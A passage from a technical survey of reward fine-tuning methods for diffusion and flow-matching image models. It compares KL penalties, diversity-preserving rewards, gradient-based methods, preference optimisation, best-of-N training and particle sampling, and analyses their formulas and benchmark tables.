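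The timing of the comparison also favoured DDPO. The aesthetic score for "four wolves in the park", which was not the reward, had begun to fall before DDPO had scored 25,000 images. Black and colleagues call this overoptimisation significant, but not severe or unreasonably fast. A developer who stops in time can evidently do well without a KL term on a few short prompts, but the comparison provides little evidence that this holds for longer training.

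### The same method with and without the penalty

Liu and colleagues ran a cleaner test by training Flow-GRPO on each of its three rewards with and without the KL term. They measured the trained skill on that task's own test prompts and general quality on DrawBench, a set of varied prompts. DeQA is a vision-language model that rates distortions, damaged textures and similar faults:

| Training reward | KL penalty | Task score | DeQA | Aesthetic | ImageReward |
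|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 4.07 | 5.39 | 0.87 |
| GenEval | No | 0.95 | 2.77 | 4.93 | 0.44 |
| GenEval | Yes | 0.95 | 4.01 | 5.25 | 1.03 |
| Text rendering | No | 0.93 | 3.66 | 5.13 | 0.58 |
| Text rendering | Yes | 0.92 | 4.06 | 5.32 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | No | 23.41 | 4.16 | 6.15 | 1.24 |
| PickScore | Yes | 23.31 | 4.22 | 5.92 | 1.28 |

The GenEval rows are the best evidence for the penalty. Both models reached the same score on the task, but the model trained without the penalty lost 1.30 points of DeQA, while the model trained with it lost 0.06. The table gives no variation between runs, though a gap this large is unlikely to be chance. The text-rendering rows show the same pattern with a smaller gap.

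The GenEval reward does not protect textures, because an object detector can still recognise a bench when its textures are ruined. Flow-GRPO's KL penalty protects them because it is largest for changes to the late denoising steps, which determine fine detail. DeQA measures almost exactly the damage that this penalty discourages.

With PickScore as the reward, the KL penalty made little difference to image quality, and the aesthetic score was higher without it. Liu and colleagues suggest that PickScore overlaps with the quality measures, so raising one raises the others. Without the penalty, however, the outputs converged on one style, and different seeds gave nearly identical images. Liu and colleagues say the model stayed diverse when the penalty was used. They support this with sample images but give no diversity score, and the measures in the table could not have detected a loss of diversity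 because each rates one image at a time.

Flow-GRPO tunes the KL weight by monitoring training and adjusting the weight until the divergence stays small and nearly constant. Even with the penalty, the paper reports that reward hacking still occurs for certain prompts.

### Is the penalty just a slow way of stopping early?

Stopping training earlier is a simpler remedy. Black and colleagues cite *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) as suggesting that existing remedies, including KL regularisation, may be equivalent in practice to early stopping. For this reason, they left out the penalty and picked the last good version of each model by hand.

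In theory, early stopping could plausibly replace the KL penalty, since in an idealised case it gives exactly the tilted distribution. Choosing a stopping time would then select from the same family of models as choosing a KL weight. Real training is noisier and can damage images in ways unrelated to the reward. Early stopping limits that damage only by giving up some of the reward.

We can distinguish the two remedies by comparing models with the same reward. If the penalty only slows training, penalised and unpenalised models should produce similar images when they reach the same score. Liu and colleagues argue that they do not, since the penalised models reached nearly the same task scores as the unpenalised ones and kept their image quality. However, the penalty slowed the early part of training, and the penalised runs took longer to reach the same reward.

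That comparison would be unfair to the unpenalised model if its training had continued for long after it first reached 0.95. Passaro and colleagues avoid the problem by evaluating each model at the first checkpoint that reaches a set score. They used RAM, a 2026 method similar to *Advantage Weighted Matching*. RAM's penalty is the squared distance between the tuned and pretrained velocities, and the developer sets its weight. For text rendering, the results at a reward of 0.96 were as follows, with standard deviations over three runs:

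| Penalty weight | Relative training time | Distance from original | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 219 ± 24 | 0.128 ± 0.010 |
| 4 | 1.85 | 138 ± 7 | 0.185 ± 0.004 |
| 5 | 2.05 | 137 ± 5 | 0.192 ± 0.005 |

The distance is an FID between 64 images from the tuned model and 64 from the original, computed separately for each prompt. Diversity is the average dissimilarity between images made from the same prompt, measured by DreamSim, which is trained to match human judgements of visual similarity. The original model's diversity was 0.258.

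Raising the KL penalty's weight from 2 to 5 increased diversity by half and cut the distance by more than a third, but training took about twice as long. The three rows would agree if the penalty were equivalent to early stopping, so this is good evidence against the equivalence for this task. The effect was weaker on GenEval, where raising the weight from 1 to 3 increased diversity from 0.163 to 0.184, about one standard deviation at the lower weight (0.021).

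The experiment has no run without the penalty, and RAM's penalty is only loosely related to a KL divergence because it weights the noise levels heuristically. The range of useful penalty weights was also narrow. With a weight of 6 on text rendering, or 4 on GenEval, the model no longer reached the highest scores.

### Losing variety despite the penalty

The same measurements show that a penalised model can lose much of its variety. On GenEval prompts, the original Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium had a diversity of 0.302. The RAM models had fallen to between 0.163 and 0.184, depending on the weight, by the time they reached a GenEval score of 0.95. A Flow-GRPO model with the same score had a diversity of 0.155, about half the original value. Diversity was even lower for the faster methods that train on the forward process, at 0.109 for DiffusionNFT and 0.095 for *Advantage Weighted Matching*,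 though Passaro and colleagues tested only one model of each.

Some of this decline is desirable. The original model got more than a third of GenEval images wrong, and wrong images add to diversity. When a prompt asks for four giraffes, pictures with two or three should disappear. A fairer baseline would be the diversity of the original model's correct images, which the paper's table doesn't include.

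This explanation fits DrawBench less well, because its prompts were not used in training. The RAM models' diversity on DrawBench fell from 0.274 to between 0.193 and 0.214. Training the model to count and position objects apparently also made its pictures of other subjects more alike.

The KL divergence is a weak defence against this kind of loss of variety. Suppose a tuned model loses nearly all its variety, making only images from a set that the original model produced one time in a thousand, in the same relative proportions. Its divergence from the original is $\ln 1000\approx6.9$ nats. The small shift to every latent value considered earlier changes each image only slightly, yet it gives a divergence of 82 nats.

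The penalty for this loss is also small in units of reward. At 0.012 units per nat, the rate in the earlier Flow-GRPO example, restricting the model to one image in a thousand adds a penalty of 0.08. The restriction would therefore improve the penalised objective if it raised average reward by more than 0.08.

Collapse can thus be the correct solution to the stated problem, as GX-Chen and colleagues also argue, but it isn't always. Images with equal rewards keep their pretrained proportions at the optimum, so a reward that only checks the objects in a picture should leave the lighting, style and background of correct pictures as varied as before. If equally correct images have become less varied, training has not reached the optimum.

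### Rewarding the distribution directly

Passaro and colleagues propose to measure the generated images themselves and add the result to the reward. They call the method DFR, for *distributional functional rewards*. It keeps the velocity penalty, which stabilises training, and adds a second penalty, $\mathcal{R}(p)$, on the distribution of finished images:

$$\mathbb{E}_p[r(x)] - \lambda\,\mathcal{R}(p) - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_\text{pre}).$$

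A policy gradient needs a reward for each image, whereas $\mathcal{R}$ describes the whole distribution. The link is the derivative of $\mathcal{R}$. Let $r_{\mathcal{R}}(x;p)$ be the rate at which $\mathcal{R}$ falls when a model with distribution $p$ starts to make image $x$ slightly more often. If $\mathcal{R}$ is convex, the best distribution satisfies

$$p^*(x)\;\propto\;p_\text{pre}(x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x)+\lambda\,r_{\mathcal{R}}(x;p^*)}{\beta}\right).$$

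This is the familiar tilt with an extra reward. Because $p^*$ appears on both sides, the extra reward can't be calculated in advance, so the training program estimates it from the current model. For each prompt, it generates a group of images, computes $r_{\mathcal{R}}$ for each image from the rest of the group, subtracts the group's average, and adds $\lambda$ times the result to the image's ordinary advantage.

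One version uses the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), which compares two distributions through the distances between their samples. Its extra reward is

$$r_\text{MMD}(x;p) = \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim p}\lVert x-x'\rVert^b - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\text{pre}}\lVert x-y\rVert^b, \qquad 0<b<2.$$

The first term favours images far from the tuned model's other images, and the second favours images close to the original model's. In the earlier example, the data are split equally between −1 and +1. If tuning has raised the share of +1 to 90% and $b=1$, the extra reward is $0.2-1=-0.8$ for +1 and $1.8-1=+0.8$ for −1, so training moves the model back towards an even split, where both extra rewards are zero.

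An exact KL penalty on finished images would also push the fine-tuned model towards the original, but MMD can be computed from samples alone, without their probabilities. Passaro and colleagues compute it on the model's compressed images, using eight reference images per prompt from the original model.

A second version penalises the Fréchet distance, the distance used in FID, between image features of the tuned and original models. The DreamSim version rewards each image for differing from the rest of its group and doesn't use the original model. If an original model drew male surgeons 90% of the time, the MMD reward would pull a tuned model back to 90%, while the DreamSim reward would favour whichever gender was rarer in the group. Passaro and colleagues acknowledge that staying close to the pretrained distribution preserves its biases as well as its diversity.

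At a GenEval score of 0.95, the results were:

| Model | Distance from original | Diversity, GenEval prompts | Diversity, DrawBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.302 | 0.274 |
| Flow-GRPO | 114 | 0.155 | 0.189 |
| RAM, weight 2 | 117 | 0.170 | 0.208 |
| RAM, weight 3 | 113 | 0.184 | 0.214 |
| DFR with MMD | 111 | 0.200 | 0.224 |
| DFR with Fréchet distance | 111 | 0.199 | 0.231 |
| DFR with DreamSim | 115 | 0.218 | 0.233 |

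The DFR models used a velocity penalty of weight 2. The RAM and DFR figures are averages over three runs. Each set has only 64 images, so even two batches from the original model would be some distance apart. The table doesn't include that distance, so its figures are useful only for comparing rows.

All three versions were modestly more diverse than any RAM model. Compared with RAM at weight 3, the MMD version recovered about 14% of the diversity lost on GenEval prompts and the DreamSim version about 29%. The DreamSim version had an advantage on this measure, because the diversity score comes from another branch of the model that supplied its reward. The differences in distance from the original were within the variation between runs.

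The DFR versions' advantage in diversity was larger at a score of 0.96. RAM reached that score in every run only at weight 2, where its diversity was 0.174, compared with 0.193 to 0.225 for the DFR versions. On text rendering, the version with the Fréchet distance had a distance of 121 and a diversity of 0.213, compared with 137 and 0.192 for RAM at weight 5.

DFR added 3% to 9% to the time per training step. The MMD version took about 7% longer than RAM at weight 3 to reach a GenEval score of 0.95, so the added variety took little extra training time. But DFR has an additional weight, $\lambda$, to tune together with the velocity penalty. RAM was tested only at whole-number weights, so a finer search might have narrowed the gap. All the experiments also used the same image model.

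### Other ways to hold on to variety

Passaro and colleagues summarise several related methods that change the reward or the penalty. GARDO (2025) increases the reward of high-quality images that are far from their nearest neighbours. DiverseGRPO (2025) clusters images by meaning and gives bonuses that depend on cluster size. Neither bonus comes from an explicit objective for the whole distribution, so it is harder to say what distribution fully successful training would produce.

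DDRL, also from 2025, reverses the order of the KL divergence and measures it from a fixed set of data. In practice, the model continues to train on real images or on samples from the pretrained model while it is optimised for the reward. Like the supervised penalties in the DPOK paper, this helps the model keep producing the kinds of image it already could, but does little to stop it producing bad new ones. Preventing those depends on the reward, and a flawed reward may have caused them.

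Barceló and colleagues keep the objective unchanged but restrict which sampling steps the reward can change. In one experiment, they started sampling with a tuned model, switched to the original partway through, and found that tuning the noisiest steps affected the images most. They infer that training these early steps too hard destroys variety, because these steps determine the overall structure of a face.

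Their method, *hierarchical reward fine-tuning*, starts each training trajectory from a clean image with noise added up to an intermediate step. The large features are already in place, and DDPO trains only the remaining steps. One version chooses the starting step automatically, by looking for a large gain in reward with little change from the starting image. Barceló and colleagues report more diversity than ordinary DDPO at a similar average reward on file size and aesthetic score. Their baseline had no KL penalty, so the comparison doesn't show whether the method preserves more variety than a penalty would. The method would also suit some rewards badly. A model that puts the dog on the wrong side of the bench has to learn a different layout, which it would learn in the early steps that this method skips.

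## How else can the tilted distribution be reached?

Policy gradients use only the value of the reward, so training relies on trial and error to find which changes to an image raise its score. Developers can often calculate how each pixel affects the score instead, because reward models such as ImageReward and PickScore are neural networks. Other developers may have no reward function, only pairs of images that people have compared. For a single prompt, using extra computation on each image may take less computation overall than training anything.

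### Differentiating through the sampler

Once the sampler has drawn its random noise, the finished image is a fixed function of the network's weights. DRaFT (direct reward fine-tuning), from *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023), differentiates that function with the chain rule:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[r(x_0)] = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial\theta}\right)^{\top}\nabla r(x_0)\right].$$

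The gain in precision can be large. In the one-dimensional sampler with 50 trainable shifts, where the reward is the final position, every trajectory gives the exact gradient of 1 for each shift, whereas DDPO's estimate from one trajectory had a standard deviation of about 7.1.

Differentiating through every denoising step takes a lot of memory, because the program needs the intermediate calculations from each one. DRaFT-K therefore differentiates only the last $K$ steps. The handbook *Generative Diffusion Modeling* (2024) notes that differentiating only the last step substantially improves sample efficiency. A related method, ReFL, stops partway through denoising and differentiates the reward of the predicted clean image. These shortcuts discard information about how the early steps affect the result, although tuning still changes those steps because all steps share one network.

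According to the survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025), DRaFT reached higher CLIP and aesthetic scores faster than methods based on reinforcement learning. But DRaFT by itself maximises only expected reward, so it has the same collapsed optimum as DDPO, and a developer has to stop training before it collapses. Its faster gains in reward therefore don't mean that it reaches the tilted distribution sooner. Accurate gradients also make it easy to exploit errors in the reward. The DRaFT paper does this deliberately, using prompts for a bear, a dog or a mouse with "cat" as the target class.

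If the reward has no gradient, a developer can train a differentiable network to approximate it, though the approximation adds its own errors. The survey describes one such method, LaSRO, for image models that sample in one or two steps.

### Carrying the gradient backwards

Adjoint Matching also uses the reward's gradient, but it aims at the tilted distribution. With $t=1$ as pure noise, one round of training for a flow-matching model works as follows:

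1. The current model generates a trajectory with the memoryless noise schedule, which makes the finished image independent of the starting noise.
2. The program computes the gradient $g_0 = \nabla r(x_0)/\beta$ at the finished image.
3. It carries this gradient back to the noisier states, one step at a time, using the pretrained sampler's drift $b_\text{pre}(x,t) = -2v_\text{pre}(x,t) - x/(1-t)$:
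$$g_{t+\Delta} = g_t + \Delta\,\big(\nabla_x b_\text{pre}(x_t,t)\big)^{\top} g_t.$$
4. It trains the network by least squares to output the velocity $v_\text{pre}(x_t,t) - \frac{t}{1-t}\,g_t$ at each state.

The vector $g_t$ measures how the final reward, divided by $\beta$, would change if we slightly changed the noisy image and let the pretrained sampler finish with the same random noise. Its average over the ideal model's trajectories is $\nabla V_t/\beta$, the scaled gradient of the soft value, which the tilt adds to the score. Adjoint Matching therefore learns this correction by ordinary regression, without a separate network for the soft value.

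For a flow-matching model of the Gaussian example, with reward $r(x)=x$ and $\beta=0.5$, the carried gradient is

$$g_t = \frac{2(1-t)}{t^2+(1-t)^2}.$$

The correction is 2 at the finished sample, 0.24 at $t=0.9$ and zero at pure noise. These values are exact at every state, so each trajectory gives a noiseless target. With a real reward, trajectories through the same state can give different targets, and the regression averages them.

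The full gradient of the KL-regularised objective includes terms for how the tuned model's correction and penalty depend on the noisy state. *Adjoint Matching* shows that these terms average to zero at the optimum and leaves them out, which saves computation and can reduce noise. Before the optimum, the updates no longer follow the exact gradient, but the paper proves that the expected loss still has only one critical point, the correct solution.

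The experiments started from a text-to-image flow-matching model and used ImageReward as the reward, with 40,000 training prompts and 1,000 test prompts. The methods had roughly equal training times. The table gives averages over three runs, using the deterministic sampler after tuning. HPS v2 is a preference score that training did not use, and diversity is the average DreamSim distance between images for the same prompt:

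| Method | ClipScore | PickScore | HPS v2 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 28.3 | 18.2 | 17.9 | 56.5 |
| DPO | 27.8 | 17.9 | 17.3 | 54.1 |
| ReFL | 30.1 | 19.1 | 23.1 | 32.7 |
| DRaFT-1 | 31.0 | 19.4 | 24.4 | 27.4 |
| DRaFT-40 | 30.1 | 19.5 | 24.1 | 36.5 |
| Full differentiation, β = 0.00008 | 29.3 | 18.8 | 19.7 | 53.4 |
| Adjoint Matching, β = 0.001 | 31.4 | 19.6 | 23.3 | 43.1 |
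| Adjoint Matching, β = 0.00008 | 31.7 | 19.8 | 24.5 | 37.2 |

Adjoint Matching's clearest advantage over DRaFT-1 is diversity. At the smaller $\beta$, it leads on HPS v2 by only 0.1, less than one standard error. DRaFT-40, which differentiates through 40 steps, kept about as much diversity as Adjoint Matching at that setting but followed prompts less well. The comparison includes no policy-gradient method, so we can't use it to rank Adjoint Matching against DDPO or Flow-GRPO.

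The results also suggest that at least one of two methods, Adjoint Matching and "full differentiation", was far from its theoretical target when training ended. Full differentiation optimises the same KL-regularised objective as Adjoint Matching, by backpropagating through the whole sampler. With the same $\beta$, both should end at the same distribution, yet the HPS v2 score is 19.7 for full differentiation and 24.5 for Adjoint Matching.

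The samplers also differed in practice. Before tuning, the model's ClipScore was 28.3 with the deterministic sampler and 24.2 with the memoryless one, a gap larger than the improvement from tuning.

### Learning from pairs of images

*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a textbook, lists the drawbacks of reinforcement learning from human feedback: it is unstable, needs new samples for every update, keeps several large models in memory, and can exploit flaws in the reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) avoids the separate reward model by solving the formula for the tilted distribution for the reward:

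$$r(x) = \beta\log\frac{p^*(x)}{p_\text{pre}(x)} + \beta\log Z.$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers $x^+$ to $x^-$ depends only on the difference between their rewards, so $Z$ cancels. Replacing $p^*$ with the model being trained turns this into a prediction about people's choices:

$$P(x^+\succ x^-) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}, \qquad m = \beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^+)}{p_\text{pre}(x^+)} - \beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^-)}{p_\text{pre}(x^-)}.$$

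Training adjusts $\theta$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If the Bradley–Terry assumption holds and the pairs cover all the relevant images, the best model is the tilted distribution.

For a diffusion model, the image probabilities in $m$ are intractable. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) describes how Diffusion-DPO, by Wallace and colleagues, gets round this. It writes the loss over whole trajectories, bounds it from above with Jensen's inequality, and replaces the step probabilities with denoising errors. In practice, the program adds noise $\epsilon^+$ and $\epsilon^-$ to the two images and compares the tuned network's errors with the pretrained network's:

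$$\Delta = \Big(\lVert\epsilon^+-\epsilon_\theta^+\rVert^2 - \lVert\epsilon^+-\epsilon_\text{pre}^+\rVert^2\Big) - \Big(\lVert\epsilon^--\epsilon_\theta^-\rVert^2 - \lVert\epsilon^--\epsilon_\text{pre}^-\rVert^2\Big).$$

*Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the loss as $\log(1+e^{\beta T\omega_t\Delta})$, where $\omega_t$ is a weight for the noise level. Suppose the pretrained network's error is 1.00 on both images and $\beta T\omega_t=10$. If tuning lowers the error to 0.95 on the preferred image and raises it to 1.02 on the other, then $\Delta=-0.07$ and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.40.

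Errors of 1.05 and 1.12 would give the same $\Delta$ and the same loss, even though the network has become worse at denoising both images. The loss depends only on the gap between the errors, so a developer also has to check that image quality has not declined.

Diffusion-DPO needs no reward function and generates no images during training, so each update takes little compute. Its weakness, shared with DPOK's supervised penalties, is that training never includes the noisy states that the tuned model produces. D3PO, a variant that Liu and colleagues describe, takes its noisy images from the model's own denoising process instead of adding noise to finished ones. In the Adjoint Matching comparison, DPO scored slightly below the original model on every quality measure, but the version that generates new images during training did well in the Flow-GRPO experiments.

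### Training on the best samples

Exact rejection sampling discards nearly every sample when $\beta$ is small. Anil and colleagues study a more practical method, GRAFT, which generates $M$ images for a prompt, keeps the $K$ with the highest rewards, and trains on them with the ordinary pretraining loss.

Keeping the highest-reward image out of $M$ also samples from a tilted distribution, but for a different reward. Let $F(r)$ be the fraction of the pretrained model's images with a reward below $r$. Keeping the best of $M$ images multiplies the pretrained density by $M\,F(r(x))^{M-1}$, which is the tilt for the reward $\beta(M-1)\log F(r(x))$. The selection depends only on how the images rank, so rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 1, 2, 300 lead to the same choice.

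The rule also determines the KL divergence of finished images, so nobody has to calculate an image's probability. The divergence is $\ln 4 - 3/4 \approx 0.64$ nats for the best of four and at most $\ln 10\approx2.3$ nats for the best ten of 100. The tuned model can still have a different divergence, because it learns the new distribution from a limited number of images.

A variant called P-GRAFT trains on noisy states instead of finished images. It finishes each trajectory, scores the final image, and keeps the intermediate states that led to the highest-scoring images. The tuned model then denoises up to that intermediate step, and the pretrained model does the rest. Anil and colleagues justify this by arguing that the final reward is a less reliable guide to an earlier state, but the distribution of noisier states is easier to learn.

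P-GRAFT leaves the last steps untilted. In the lighthouse example at $\beta=1$, tilting only the halfway state gives $28.9\%\times\tfrac12\approx14.4\%$ engravings, compared with 21.1% under the full tilt.

Anil and colleagues compared both versions with DDPO on Stable Diffusion 2. The reward was VQAScore, which rates how well an image matches its prompt. Training used prompts from GenAI-Bench and kept the best ten of 100 images. The scores below are also VQAScores, multiplied by 100, including those on GenEval's prompts:

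| Model | GenAI-Bench | T2I-CompBench++ | GenEval prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.9 | 69.2 | 73.5 |
| DDPO | 65.7 | 68.0 | 72.1 |
| GRAFT | 70.5 | 75.7 | 79.9 |
| P-GRAFT, last quarter left to the original | 71.9 | 76.1 | 81.0 |

DDPO used more samples and computation than GRAFT but lowered the score it was trained to raise. Anil and colleagues tried other settings, including a KL penalty and a separate advantage estimate for each prompt, without significant improvement. The result shows that DDPO can be hard to get working on a broad set of prompts, but not how GRAFT compares with a policy-gradient method that works.

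In Black and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, DDPO clearly beat sparse reward-weighted regression, which is very similar to GRAFT. Those experiments used simpler prompts and different rewards, so neither comparison establishes a general ranking.

Training on finished samples raised the share of stable molecules only from 90.5% to 90.8%, while P-GRAFT reached 92.6% with a ninth of the samples. The P-GRAFT version that switched to the pretrained model halfway through generation gave no improvement, as expected from the earlier finding that the halfway state contains very little information about a molecule's stability.

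### Applying the tilt in small steps

Pachebat and colleagues split the tilt $e^{r/\beta}$ into $N$ smaller tilts of $e^{r/(N\beta)}$. For a small tilt, the change in the score is approximately a covariance:

$$\nabla\log p_t^{k} \approx \nabla\log p_t^{k-1} + \frac{1}{N\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\nabla_{x_t}\log q(x_t\mid x_0),\,r(x_0)\,\big|\,x_t\big).$$

Iterative Tilting explicitly targets the tilted distribution and needs only reward values. In each round, the current model generates samples, the reward function evaluates them, and a copy of the network learns the adjusted score. That copy generates the samples for the next round. In the Gaussian example, 20 rounds would each move the mean by 0.1, for a total of 2.

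The only test so far was on points in a plane. The original distribution had two clusters, centred at $(-2,0)$ and $(2,0)$, and the reward was four times the vertical coordinate, so the correct tilt moves both clusters up by 2. Pachebat and colleagues report that the method recovers this target, but their figures do not support the claim well. The squared error of the mean was between 1.6 and 2.2, so the mean was at least 1.26 away from the correct value. The average negative log-likelihood was between 6.3 and 7.2 nats, whereas a correctly tilted model should have about the same value as the original model on its own distribution, 3.3 nats, because the target has the same shape.

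Using more rounds did not consistently improve the results. The covariance formula is exact for this reward and these clusters, whatever the number of rounds, so approximation error cannot explain this. Training error is a more likely cause, because the program estimates each covariance from a single sample, without subtracting a baseline from the reward, and errors carry over from each round to the next. Increasing the number of rounds from 20 to 200 also raised the running time from about one minute to eleven.

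### Resampling a population of partial images

A particle method generates several images, or *particles*, at once without changing the model's weights. At certain steps, it copies the promising ones and drops others. *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models* (2025) introduced this approach for diffusion models as Feynman–Kac steering. *Feynman-Kac-Flow* (2025) adapts it to flow matching.

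Suppose that four lighthouse pictures are halfway through denoising, with $\beta=1$. One is a pattern of lines and three are patterns of soft patches. The weight of each comes from its soft value and equals $e^{V_t/\beta}$:

| Particle | Weight | Chance on each draw | Expected copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines | 5.05 | 54.9% | 2.2 |
| Patches | 1.38 | 15.0% | 0.6 |
| Patches | 1.38 | 15.0% | 0.6 |
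| Patches | 1.38 | 15.0% | 0.6 |

The program draws four new particles from these, with replacement, and might get lines, lines, patches, lines. It then resets the weights and continues denoising. Fresh noise makes the copies develop into different pictures, whereas a deterministic sampler would keep them identical.

At the end, a second weight corrects for the tilt that the first weight already applied. A lines particle that became an engraving gets $e^2/5.05=1.46$, and one that became a watercolour gets $e/5.05=0.54$. The two weights for an engraving multiply to $5.05\times1.46=e^2$, the full tilt. *SteerX* (2025) states the general requirement for diffusion models, which is that the weights along each path must multiply to $e^{r(x_0)/\beta}$.

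Any weights that satisfy this condition give the tilted distribution in the limit of infinitely many particles. The intermediate weights can come from a crude estimate, such as the reward of the predicted clean image, because the last weight corrects the error. Gradient guidance with the same estimate has no such correction. A poor estimate still wastes particles, since the program may drop the ones that would have turned out best.

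With a finite number of particles, the result is biased towards the pretrained model. In the example, all four particles are patches in 66% of batches, and resampling cannot create a pattern of lines in those batches. Averaged over all batches, lines make up 10% of the particles before resampling and 20.2% after it, compared with 28.9% under the exact tilt. With 100 particles, lines would make up about 28.5% after resampling.

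When $\beta$ is very small, the method comes close to picking only the particle with the highest estimated reward. At $\beta=0.001$, a gap of 0.01 in estimated reward gives one particle about 22,000 times the weight of another, so nearly all the copies come from a single particle.

Mattar and Freedman use particle weights to combine several diffusion models and tilt the combined distribution. They add $r/\beta$ to each particle's log-weight in fractions along the sampling path, computing $r$ on a completed version of the particle. With a deterministic sampler, that completed version is the particle's actual endpoint, so the fractions add up to the full tilt. In their two-dimensional Gaussian test, the error in the combined distribution fell as the number of particles grew. Their other test used small images of handwritten digits, so it gives little indication of how much compute the method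 would need with a modern image generator.

Particle methods need no training and work with any prompt and black-box rewards. But generating with $k$ particles takes about $k$ times as many network calls as generating one image, plus the reward evaluations, and the user has to repeat this computation for every new prompt.

### Learning to choose the starting noise

Eyring and colleagues leave the denoising steps alone and tilt the starting noise instead, for fast generators that need only one or a few steps. If a deterministic generator $G$ turns noise $x_T$ into an image, then drawing the noise from

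$$p^*(x_T)\;\propto\;\mathcal{N}(x_T;0,I)\;e^{r(G(x_T))/\beta}$$

makes the finished images follow the tilted distribution exactly. A *noise hypernetwork* $f$ learns to approximate this by changing ordinary noise $x_T$ to $x_T+f(x_T)$. With the KL weight written out, its training loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac{\beta}{2}\lVert f(x_T)\rVert^2 - r\big(G(x_T+f(x_T))\big)\Big].$$

The first term approximates the KL divergence between the new noise and the old. That divergence is an upper bound on the divergence between the resulting image distributions, because both noise distributions pass through the same generator. If $G$ returns its input unchanged, $r(x)=x$ and $\beta=0.5$, the best $f$ adds 2 to every input. The penalty is then 2 nats, which equals the exact divergence.

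For more complex functions, the penalty is guaranteed to be accurate only if $f$ changes very slowly with its input. Eyring and colleagues bound the error by $d\,(-\ln(1-L)-L)$, where $d$ is the number of noise values and $L<1$ limits how fast $f$ can change. For 16,384 values, the bound is 0.8 nats at $L=0.01$ but 88 nats at $L=0.1$, though the actual error may be much smaller.

Training differentiates through the reward and the generator, which is practical because the generator takes few steps. The hypernetwork reuses the generator's frozen weights with a small trainable adapter and adds one network call per image. This roughly doubles the computation for a one-step model, but searching for good noise separately for each image can take more than ten minutes. Eyring and colleagues report that their method recovers a substantial part of that search's benefit on SD-Turbo, SANA-Sprint and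 FLUX-Schnell.

### Choosing a route

Some methods work only with certain types of reward, and the choice among the rest depends largely on how many images are needed. Training is worthwhile when many users will share the tuned model, while particle methods suit a few images or a reward that changes often.

| Route | Needed from the reward | Prompts | Where the computation goes |
|---|---|---|---|
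| DDPO, DPOK, Flow-GRPO | Values only | Many, or one used heavily | Training, with new images every round |
| DRaFT | Gradient | Many | Training, with high memory use unless truncated; no tilted target |
| Adjoint Matching | Gradient | Many | Training, with a backward pass along each trajectory |
| Diffusion-DPO | No reward function, only preference pairs | Many, if the pairs cover them | Training on existing images |
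| GRAFT, P-GRAFT | Ranking of images | Many | One large batch of images, then ordinary training |
| Iterative Tilting | Values only | Not yet tested on images | Many rounds of sampling and training |
| Particle methods | Values only | One or a few | Every image |
| Noise hypernetworks | Gradient | Many, with a fast generator | Training, plus one network call per image |
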